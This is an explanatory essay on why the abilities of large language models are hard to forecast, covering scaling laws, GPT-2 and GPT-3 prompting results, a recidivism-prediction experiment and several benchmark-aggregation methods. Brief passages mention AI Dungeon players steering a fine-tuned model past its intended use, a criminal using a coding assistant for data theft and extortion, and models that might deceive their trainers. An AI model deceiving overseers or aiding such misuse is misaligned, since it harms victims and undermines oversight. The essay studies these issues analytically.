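# Why the capabilities of large self-supervised models are hard to forecast

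## The 2021 argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Before training a model, developers can estimate fairly well how good its predictions will be on average, but it is much harder to estimate which tasks it will be able to perform, such as adding long numbers or writing a working program. Its abilities are hard to determine even after training, because it can fail at a task when asked one way and succeed when asked another.

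*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) is a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University. It introduced the term *foundation model* for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of its main examples is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote the section on AI safety, which includes a paragraph giving three reasons why it is hard to establish what such models can do. Following the paragraph requires some knowledge of how developers train and test these models.

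### Training and testing a language model

Training starts from a large body of text, which software cuts into *tokens*, which can be short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text that averaged 1.4 tokens per word, with a vocabulary of 50,257 different tokens. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Researchers call the method *self-supervised* because the raw data provide the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens the exercise to autocomplete.

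The model's *parameters* are the numbers that the training program adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its predecessor GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about six operations per parameter for each training token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

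Developers measure prediction quality by the *loss*. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.61. A program that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would always have a loss of 10.8. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens of text held back from training.

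People mostly want a model to perform particular tasks, called *downstream tasks*, rather than to reach a low loss. Researchers measure success at these tasks with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. To make GPT-3 attempt an item, the tester writes a *prompt*, a text whose natural continuation would be the answer. Bowman's example is the unfinished sentence "The translation of 'cat' in French is". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes a *zero-shot* prompt, which contains only an instruction, from a *few-shot* prompt, which also contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, but *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of the task, does.

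A benchmark score depends on the prompt and the scoring rule as well as the model. A *capability* is broader, covering what the model can do under at least one way of asking. Most of the trouble with the third Stanford reason comes from this difference between scores and capabilities.

### What a scaling law predicts

Loss falls as training compute grows, and it falls regularly enough for researchers to fit a formula to it. They call such a formula a *scaling law*. A common form is

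L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

where C is the training compute, L(C) is the loss at the end of training, and L0, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from a series of smaller training runs. The second term shrinks towards zero as compute grows. What remains is L0, the *irreducible loss*. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret it as the unpredictability of the data themselves: many different words can sensibly follow "For lunch we had", and no model, however large, can know which one the writer chose.

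Realistic values come from the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 data points from an earlier study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues had trained over 400 models, and fitted the loss with an exponent of 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for number of tokens. If developers divide their compute between the two in the best proportion, the exponent for compute is the product of these two exponents divided by their sum, as *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling for high-energy physics, explains. This gives b ≈ 0.178, with L0 ≈ 1.82 and a ≈ 2,700.

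| Training compute (FLOP) | a·C^(−b) | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.49 | 2.31 | 10% |
| 10^23 | 0.22 | 2.04 | 13% |
| 10^25 | 0.10 | 1.92 | 15% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes a little over half of the remaining loss above the floor. The largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. Their training used less than 10^23 FLOP, so the lower two rows are extrapolations.

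Developers do extrapolate in this way. OpenAI fitted a law of this form to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). That is impressive, but it is one forecast by a team with close control over its training runs, and the fitting is easier to get wrong than the simple formula suggests. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann and colleagues had published faulty constants for one of their three methods, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, instead of the 20 or so implied by the corrected ones.

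Even correct fitting leaves some doubt. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs from the literature, applied the standard fitting method, and then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the resulting curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute they implied for a given target loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard method failed to find the best fit. But on artificial data they also found two curves, both within 1% of the best possible fit, that differed by a factor of about 75. Because the curves are so flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Loss itself therefore seems predictable, but the compute needed to reach a given loss seems rather less so.

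Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not predict how well a model does any particular task, because the loss is an average over recipes, court rulings, computer code and everything else in the test text. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and that a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero. The model has learned to add, but the average loss falls by only 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a graph. When Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, they warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in capability, much as the steady growth of an economy doesn't show which technologies lie behind it.

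### The three reasons

The paragraph by Tamkin, Keeling, Ryan and von Arx comes at the end of section 4.9.2, "Current foundation models and AI safety". It follows a discussion of what more advanced systems might do, such as deceive the people who train them. They write that before any of that arises, there is near-term work to do in "characterizing and forecasting the capabilities of current self-supervised foundation models". Three aspects of the models make this work hard.

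The 2021 argument begins with the generality of foundation models. People can use such a model for many purposes, including ones its developers did not foresee, so a list of current and planned applications will not cover all of its uses.

They next discuss emergence, arguing that even within one application, capabilities grow and change in unexpected ways as models get larger. Their example is that GPT-3 can be steered by prompting, an ability GPT-2 had barely shown. They add that no one knows what future models will bring.

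The last point in the 2021 argument is that models are sensitive to their prompts. Even when the application and model size are fixed, a model's capabilities are hard to determine. GPT-3 gets much better at addition when the numbers contain commas, and small rewordings of a prompt can have large effects on other tasks.

They therefore conclude that it is hard to say definitively that any task is beyond a current prompt-based model, because nobody can try every possible prompt. They consider this a major challenge for reasoning about catastrophic risks.

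The word "emergent" has two meanings in the Stanford report, and they need different evidence. In their introduction, Bommasani and colleagues call a system's behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In that sense, nearly everything a language model does is emergent. Nobody programs it to translate, for example. The safety section makes the stronger claim that abilities change unexpectedly with scale. An ability that nobody designed could still improve along a smooth curve, which a forecaster could extend. Researchers have to measure abilities to find out whether they improve this way.

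The conclusion about prompts rests on the fact that one success is enough to show that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that it did not do the task when asked in that way. To prove by testing that a model can't do a task, one would have to try every prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

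How much this matters depends on how strictly one reads "definitely". Engineers and doctors rarely have proof that something cannot happen, so they act on accumulated evidence that it is unlikely. A hundred varied, competent attempts that all fail are stronger evidence than one failure, though still not proof. One can also rule out some tasks without testing. Bowman points to hard limits on how much text a model can take in at once and how much computation it can perform for each word it produces. GPT-3 can take in at most 2,048 tokens, so no prompt alone will get it to compare the first and last chapters of a long novel it has never seen. The argument therefore holds best for tasks that fit within such limits and that testers have failed to get a model to do after modest effort. For those tasks, it remains an open question how much effort is enough to conclude that the model cannot do them.

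### Forecasting and characterising

"Characterizing and forecasting" covers two problems with different remedies. Forecasting means using results from small models to predict what a large model will do before anyone has trained it. No test can settle this in advance, so the forecast depends on whether the trend across the small models continues. Characterising means finding out what an existing model can do. Anyone with access can run another test, within the limits of time, money and imagination. GPT-3, for example, performs better on hard problems when the prompt asks it to write out its reasoning. The model already had this ability when it was broadly released to the public, but according to Bowman, users found it only several months later.

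Emergence is one reason forecasting is hard. If an ability is absent from every small model, forecasters have no curve to extend from those models' results. Once the large model exists, a tester who thinks of the ability can check for it, even if it appeared suddenly.

Prompt sensitivity makes it hard to characterise an existing model, since any score might have been higher with another wording. It also affects forecasts, though less directly, because each point on a forecaster's trend line is a score obtained with a particular prompt.

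The models' generality affects both problems. Testers check an existing model only for uses they have thought of, and forecasters draw curves only for tasks that someone has chosen to measure.

Tamkin and his co-authors' conclusion is about current models, so it concerns only characterising and does not depend on emergence. A reader who believed that every ability grows smoothly with scale could still agree that failed prompts do not prove inability. A method that found the best prompt for every task would resolve the worry about existing models but leave the next model's abilities as uncertain as before.

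### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

A year after the Stanford report, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made the contrast between loss and abilities into a general thesis. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argues that large generative models combine high predictability with high unpredictability. Their loss improves regularly with the resources that developers spend on training, and this improvement is loosely associated with better performance on many tasks. But nobody can predict which specific capabilities a model will have, which inputs will bring them out, or what it will produce in response. The predictable improvement encourages companies to invest, because they can be confident of getting a better model for their money, but the unpredictable capabilities mean that they cannot foresee well what will happen when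 they release it.

Ganguli and colleagues explain how both can be true by comparing the loss to a season's average weather and a specific ability to the weather on a given day. Individual days vary far more than the average does. Similarly, any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, and that part can change quickly while the whole changes slowly, as in the addition example above.

The comparison shows that a smooth decline in loss is compatible with abilities appearing suddenly, but not that they do appear suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues say it is not clear when or why abrupt changes happen. The comparison also does not rule out forecasting a specific ability by other means. Meteorologists predict tomorrow's weather from pressure and wind measurements rather than the seasonal average, and forecasters of abilities might likewise find a better predictor than the loss.

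They also argue that even after a model is trained, its creators and users may be unaware of most of its capabilities, because an ability can stay hidden until somebody happens to provide an input that calls for it. Like Tamkin and his co-authors, they think a model's capabilities are hard to know both before and after training.

### Training after self-supervision

A model's abilities now depend only partly on self-supervised training. A model trained only on next-token prediction tends to continue an instruction with similar text instead of carrying it out, so developers add a second stage, *post-training*. They train the model on good examples of the behaviour they want, and they use *reinforcement learning*, which makes responses that receive a high rating or reward more likely and others less likely. In 2023 this stage seemed to add little to what a model could do. OpenAI reported that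 GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from self-supervised training, and that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions with and without reinforcement learning from human feedback. More recent work gives post-training a larger role. In experiments, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning at about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters and about 28% for one of 680 million. Those models are tiny by current standards, and the best share for the largest ones may be quite different. A scaling law for next-token loss describes a model before post-training, so a forecast of the finished model's abilities also has to account for what post-training adds.

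## Uses of GPT-3 that nobody had listed

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting selected outsiders use GPT-3 through a test version of its online service. Brown and colleagues had just reported the model's results on dozens of benchmarks, including translation, question answering and arithmetic. Users soon found abilities that none of these benchmarks had measured, which is relevant to the Stanford argument about generality.

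### What users found in 2020

Sharif Shameem, a software developer, described web pages to GPT-3 in ordinary English, such as five buttons with random colours and numbers. GPT-3 responded with code in JSX, a language for building web pages, and the code often ran unchanged or after small repairs. He also made a simple to-do list this way. Other users had GPT-3 turn English descriptions into search patterns for text, and Harley Turan found that it could match emoji with plausible colour codes.

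Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically for these tasks. But its training text came mostly from the web, where code often appears next to a description of what it does. Learning how the two relate helps a model predict such pages, so a description can prompt it to write the code.

Brown and colleagues had partly foreseen these discoveries. They named code completion and storytelling in games among the possible applications of language models. But their benchmarks did not test programming, and "code completion" could mean anything from finishing a line to building a working program. Developers can correctly predict the broad kinds of use and still not know what the model will do for somebody with a particular idea.

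AI Dungeon, a text game, showed that even a deliberately narrow product can have unlisted uses. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game's makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues described this as backdoor access to GPT-3 in general. Fine-tuning had made fantasy text more likely without removing the model's other abilities, so anyone who approved AI Dungeon as a fantasy game would have unknowingly allowed GPT-3's other uses too.

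### The recidivism experiment

Ganguli and colleagues looked for an unlisted ability themselves. They chose recidivism prediction, the task of judging whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS, a commercial program, scores this risk from 137 facts about defendants and their criminal records, excluding race. The news organisation ProPublica had published data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS scores and whether they reoffended within two years. ProPublica found the scores inaccurate and racially biased.

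Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had then given such cases to people with little or no experience of criminal justice, whose predictions showed similar errors and biases. Ganguli and colleagues gave their language models the prompts from that study. Each prompt listed a defendant's sex, age, current charge, earlier convictions and juvenile charges, followed by the question of whether the person would commit another crime within two years. A second version also included the defendant's race. The experimenters placed 50 other randomly chosen cases, with the correct answers, before the question. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

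| Predictor | Accuracy | Ratio of false-positive rates, Black to white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

A false positive here is a person who was predicted to reoffend but did not. The ratio compares the false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and a fair predictor would score 1. With race in the prompt, the language model had a more unequal ratio than COMPAS, but its false positive rates were lower in both groups, at 30% for Black and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. The language model's rates give a ratio of about 2.4 rather than 2.21, so the published figures don't quite agree. The experimenters also compared accuracy between the two groups, another measure of fairness, and saw no clear trend in that ratio with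 model size. They warned that the data contain many errors and that no predictor can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

An accuracy of 63% is modest, since about 45% of the defendants reoffended and always answering "no" would be right about 55% of the time. Dressel and Farid had found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. The language model therefore didn't need a deep understanding of crime, and the 50 solved cases helped it a good deal. Ganguli and colleagues suspect its bias came partly from those cases and partly from its training text.

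Accuracy rose gradually with model size, so the experiment is better evidence of generality than of sudden abilities. The developers learned only by testing that their general text predictor came within three percentage points of a tool built specifically for the task.

The experimenters agree with critics who hold that machine learning should not be used to predict recidivism, however fair the predictor. They chose the task for that reason, since readers might disagree about a subtler case. If larger models can acquire a plainly objectionable ability unnoticed, they argue, then models probably also acquire many others whose harms are harder to see. They therefore stress that the model's ability to do the task at all matters, as well as its bias in doing it.

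Ganguli and colleagues ran a second experiment on a harmless task, recommending films. The prompt gave a person's age, gender and occupation and listed films with the person's ratings, and the model predicted the person's rating of one more film on a scale from 1 to 5. The typical error (root mean square) fell smoothly with model size, from 1.06 stars for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system reached 0.82. Extending the trend, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system with this method. A company could use that forecast to decide against the approach, but the forecast could be made only after someone had thought of using a language model to recommend films.

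### Why a list of planned uses falls short

A chess program has one use because its programmers wrote it to take in chess positions and return moves. GPT-3 takes in any text, so any task that someone can put into writing is a possible use. Trying one takes minutes and needs no programming. Users also know far more occupations than the developer's staff do, and a nurse, a tax adviser or a criminal can each think of tasks that wouldn't occur to an engineer. Fine-tuning extends the range of uses further.

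A model can also combine skills. If it had only 100 separate skills, there would be 161,700 ways to choose three of them for a single job, so a developer might test every skill and still overlook most of the jobs.

Anthropic described a job of this sort in its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and extort money from them. The criminal used the assistant to break into networks, choose which data to take, analyse stolen financial records and work out how much ransom to demand. Developers already expected hacking and tested for it, but setting a ransom from the victim's accounts combines hacking with bookkeeping, and is less likely to have been on anyone's list.

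Researchers have tried to make better lists. For BIG-bench, presented in *Beyond the Imitation Game* in 2022, Srivastava and colleagues invited anyone to contribute tasks that seemed too hard for the models of the time. They collected 204 tasks from 450 authors, on subjects including linguistics, mathematics, biology, social bias and software development. An open call draws on many more people's ideas than one laboratory could, but it still collects only what contributors think of and can turn into a scorable test. BIG-bench includes a film recommendation task, for example, but Ganguli and colleagues point out that it is multiple-choice, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of ordinary recommendation systems.

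*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark, classifies possible uses by task, by the kind of text and who wrote it, and by language. It then selects 16 core scenarios from the many possible combinations and measures seven things where possible, including accuracy, robustness, bias and toxicity. Classifying uses this way makes gaps easier to see, and the paper names some, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English. But testing one use in a category can reveal little about the others. HELM tests text classification, and predicting recidivism is a kind of text classification, but a model's skill at sorting film reviews into good and bad reveals little about how it would treat defendants.

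Existing benchmarks also test some abilities less thoroughly than others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, examined which abilities 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks require. Very few questions required much skill in expressing ideas or in understanding what other people think, and spatial reasoning spanned only a narrow range of difficulty. Benchmarks also often measured something other than their stated subject. For instance, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable competence in most other areas. They argue that pooling many benchmarks, as BIG-bench does, makes this worse, because a single average mixes different skills at different levels of difficulty.

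### Many tasks, few abilities

These omissions may not matter much, because listing tasks may be the wrong approach. Nobody can list every sum a calculator can do, but its abilities are easy to understand because all those sums rely on a few operations. Language models might be similar. If a handful of underlying abilities determine how well a model does on every task, testers can measure those abilities and predict its performance on the rest. This is the best reply to the argument from generality. Researchers can test it by checking whether scores on different tasks rise and fall together, and then whether known scores predict unknown ones.

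*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compiles the scores of 77 models without instruction tuning on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other subjects. The models come from 21 families, where a family is a series of models of different sizes that one developer has trained in the same way. With eight benchmarks, each model is a point in eight dimensions. If the scores were unrelated, the points would spread in all directions. A technique called *principal component analysis* finds the direction in which the points spread most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they spread next most, and so on.

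The first direction accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three for about 97%. If the benchmarks were unrelated and equally variable, three directions out of eight would account for about 38%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Ruan and colleagues cite similar findings, including an analysis by Burnell and colleagues in which three factors explained 82% of the variation on HELM.

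Correlations like these are weaker evidence for shared abilities than they look. Among children, shoe size and reading ability are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, the 77 models varied enormously in size and training compute, and increasing either tends to raise every score, so the scores would be correlated even if they depended on separate abilities. This hardly affects prediction as long as developers keep improving every ability at once, but it matters when they improve one and not the others.

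A stricter test is to predict results that played no part in the fit. Ruan and colleagues assume that accuracy on a task depends on a model's three component scores, S1, S2 and S3:

accuracy ≈ σ(w1·S1 + w2·S2 + w3·S3 + c)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weights w1 to w3 and the constant c differ by task, and the researchers estimate them from models that have already attempted the task. Within a model family, the component scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, so compute alone is a poor predictor across families.

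By default they fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and used it to predict the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic they cut this limit to a quarter, because too many of the 47 had nearly perfect scores. They also left a mathematics benchmark out of the component scores for that task. They focused on four BIG-bench tasks on which other researchers had reported sudden gains. The formula predicted the stronger models' scores well, and much better than training compute did. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. These predictions were also accurate, which is good evidence that the method hadn't simply been tuned to old data.

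The formula did not match the trend on a task of writing words in phonetic symbols, possibly because none of the standard benchmarks measures anything close to it. Its published forecast for school mathematics problems with a plain prompt was also somewhat off. The researchers correctly predicted scores on two benchmarks of *agents*, systems in which a model acts over many steps. This is encouraging but doesn't establish much, because they made only three predictions, for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and for GPT-4 on the other.

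A more important limit for unlisted uses is that Ruan and colleagues' test left out models but no tasks. To find the weights for a task, someone must first have tried it on weaker models, and some of those must have scored above chance. This can take few models, since for school mathematics problems a well-chosen 12 predicted almost as well as the full 47. But a use that nobody has thought of has no scores to fit. The predictions also start from the stronger model's benchmark scores, so they mostly help to characterise a model that already exists. Forecasting an untrained model would require first forecasting its component scores.

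### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index carries the simplification further, by giving each model a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, maintains it. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They describe each model m by its capability C_m, and each benchmark b by its difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

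score = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%.

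The method compares models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models, but some models in between have been tested on both. These overlaps let the researchers place every model and benchmark on one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A computer program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

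The formula depends only on differences in capability, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fix them by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). On either scale, the best models' capability has risen over time, although the method doesn't use release dates or compute.

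A single capability score that combines several benchmarks predicts fairly well how long a task a model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this length at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between their capability scores and the logarithm of these time horizons on about 60% of the models that had both, then used it to predict the remaining 40%. They report an R² of 0.85, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A benchmark of difficult science questions achieved 0.75 by itself, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. A few benchmarks did better than the combined score, but on at most 13 models each.

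The number also reproduces benchmark scores reasonably well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results. But this figure appears to compare the formula with the same scores used to fit it, which is a much easier test than predicting new scores. Even so, some models clearly depart from the formula. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula implies and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for images. They also report that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second component in much the same data, which he named "Claudiness". It combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

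One would expect these exceptions if a common cause, such as scale, produces much of the agreement between benchmarks. When companies emphasise different skills, a single number is less informative. The index also depends on which benchmarks people have built, so an ability that none of them measures cannot affect it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

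### Rating what a task requires

Zhou and colleagues object that abilities extracted from correlations are hard to interpret and depend on which models and benchmarks were analysed. They started from the tasks instead, and defined 18 kinds of demand in advance. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five concern knowledge of different fields. The other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it bundles together. For example, a question that requires ten easy sums to all be right is harder than one easy sum, but needs no more mathematical skill. Raters score each demand from 0 (not needed) to 5 or above. A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

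Zhou and colleagues wrote a detailed guide for each scale and had a language model use the guides to rate all 16,108 questions. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the scales, identifies that model as GPT-4o. They then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. These abilities can be compared with a task's demands. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

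To make more accurate predictions, they trained a separate statistical program for each model. The program takes a question's 18 ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess, and gives the probability that the model will answer correctly. Predicting individual answers is harder than predicting a benchmark average. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that score alone doesn't show which questions it got wrong.

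They scored the program on pairs of questions, one that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, by checking how often the program gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing would score 50%. In an average weighted toward the more accurate of the 15 models, the program was right 84% of the time when it had trained on other questions from the same tasks, 81% on entirely new tasks, and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A large language model fine-tuned to predict success from the wording of the question did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 79% on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Describing a task by its demands therefore seems to capture something that carries over to other tasks.

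This method comes closer than the other two to covering unlisted uses, because nobody has to try the new task on a model first. Someone with a new idea can write some example questions, have them rated and get a prediction. If a model had high abilities on every scale, testers could also conclude that it could do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody had named.

The drop to 75% limits how far we can trust that conclusion. Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in their data. Their 63 tasks cover only some combinations of demands, and they had too few extremely hard questions to find the limits of the best models. Accordingly, the predictions worsened most for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering and whose limits are hardest to find. Zhou and colleagues expect better coverage to make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar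 tasks, and they may be right, but they have not yet shown it.

The ability profiles also show that abilities do not always improve together. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning were much stronger in reasoning models, even some fairly small ones. Reasoning models also scored much higher on understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. A forecaster who treated capability as one quantity that grows with size would have missed these differences. A few abilities may still be enough to describe current models well, but developers can change how those abilities relate to each other by training models differently.

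Even a perfect profile would not show whom a model's wrong answers harm, which was part of what worried Ganguli and colleagues. Their recidivism prompt contains a few facts and a yes-or-no question, so raters would probably give it low scores on most scales, and the profile would correctly suggest that a large model could answer it. But the scales measure only what a question requires, so they would not reveal that false positives were more than twice as common for Black defendants. Someone had to think of this particular use and compare the errors for the two groups to find that out.

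## Control by prompting, from GPT-2 to GPT-3

The people who found new uses for GPT-3 in 2020 controlled it entirely through the text they typed. Tamkin and his co-authors gave this kind of control as their example of emergence in the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and wrote that GPT-2 had shown "only the barest glimpses" of it. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, likewise calls the ability to do new tasks from few or no examples "mostly absent" in GPT-2. OpenAI published detailed scores for both models, so readers can check how large the change was and whether it came suddenly.

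### What GPT-2 did when prompted

In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues presented GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Like code with its descriptions, such text often contains a task together with its answer. On one page, for example, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" says the French "parfum" is somewhat better. Radford and colleagues suspected that a large enough model would learn to carry out such tasks to predict the text better.

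"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested whether GPT-2 would summarize a news article if "TL;DR:" came after it. People online often write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version of a long text. The first three sentences GPT-2 produced served as the summary. On a measure of word and phrase overlap with a reference summary, GPT-2 averaged 21.4 with the hint and 15.0 without it, so the hint clearly worked. But three sentences chosen at random from the article scored 21.0, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.6.

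For translation, the prompt contained pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new sentence and an equals sign. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically compiled dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs. Even these scores surprised Radford and colleagues, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French.

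GPT-2 was also tested on factual questions from a set called Natural Questions, again with solved examples in the prompt. It answered 4.1% correctly, and the smallest of the four versions trained answered less than 1%.

GPT-2's best result was in reading comprehension. Given a passage, a conversation about it and "A:" to mark where the answer should go, it scored 55 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, compared with 89 for people. This score equalled or beat those of three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 solved examples. But Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

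"Barest glimpses" is a fair description of GPT-2's summaries, translations and factual answers, but it understates the model's reading comprehension. Putting solved examples in the prompt was not new with GPT-3. Two of these four GPT-2 tests already did so, although the GPT-2 paper describes all its results as zero-shot.

### What GPT-3 added

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave each of them prompts with no examples, one example, or as many as would fit. One of their tasks was to remove stray symbols from a word. A few-shot prompt for it could look like this:

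```
Remove the extra symbols to recover the word.
c.o!p/p e.r = copper
l/a!n.t e/r!n = lantern
g!a.r/d e!n =
```

The natural continuation is "garden". The model has to work out the task from the prompt alone, partly by using attention to find similar passages earlier in the text. With 100 examples, accuracy on this task was 0.1% for the smallest model, 4.2% at 1.3 billion parameters (about the size of GPT-2), 27.3% at 13 billion and 67.2% at 175 billion.

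Few tasks improved so steeply. SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, gives a more typical picture:

| Parameters | No examples | One example | 32 examples | Gain from 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 9.6 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 8.8 |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 10.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 14.2 |
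| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 11.3 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 12.5 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 15.0 |

Examples helped models of every size and tended to help larger ones more. The first example provided most of the gain. Adding the other 31 lowered the smallest model's score by 4.2 points and raised the largest model's by 4.3, so the ability to benefit from many examples grew with size.

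Examples in the prompt probably help partly by showing the model what kind of answer the tester wants. In one of the eight tests, the model has to say whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would get about a third of these right. The smallest model got none right without examples and 55% with one example. It can hardly have learned to reason about passages from a single example.

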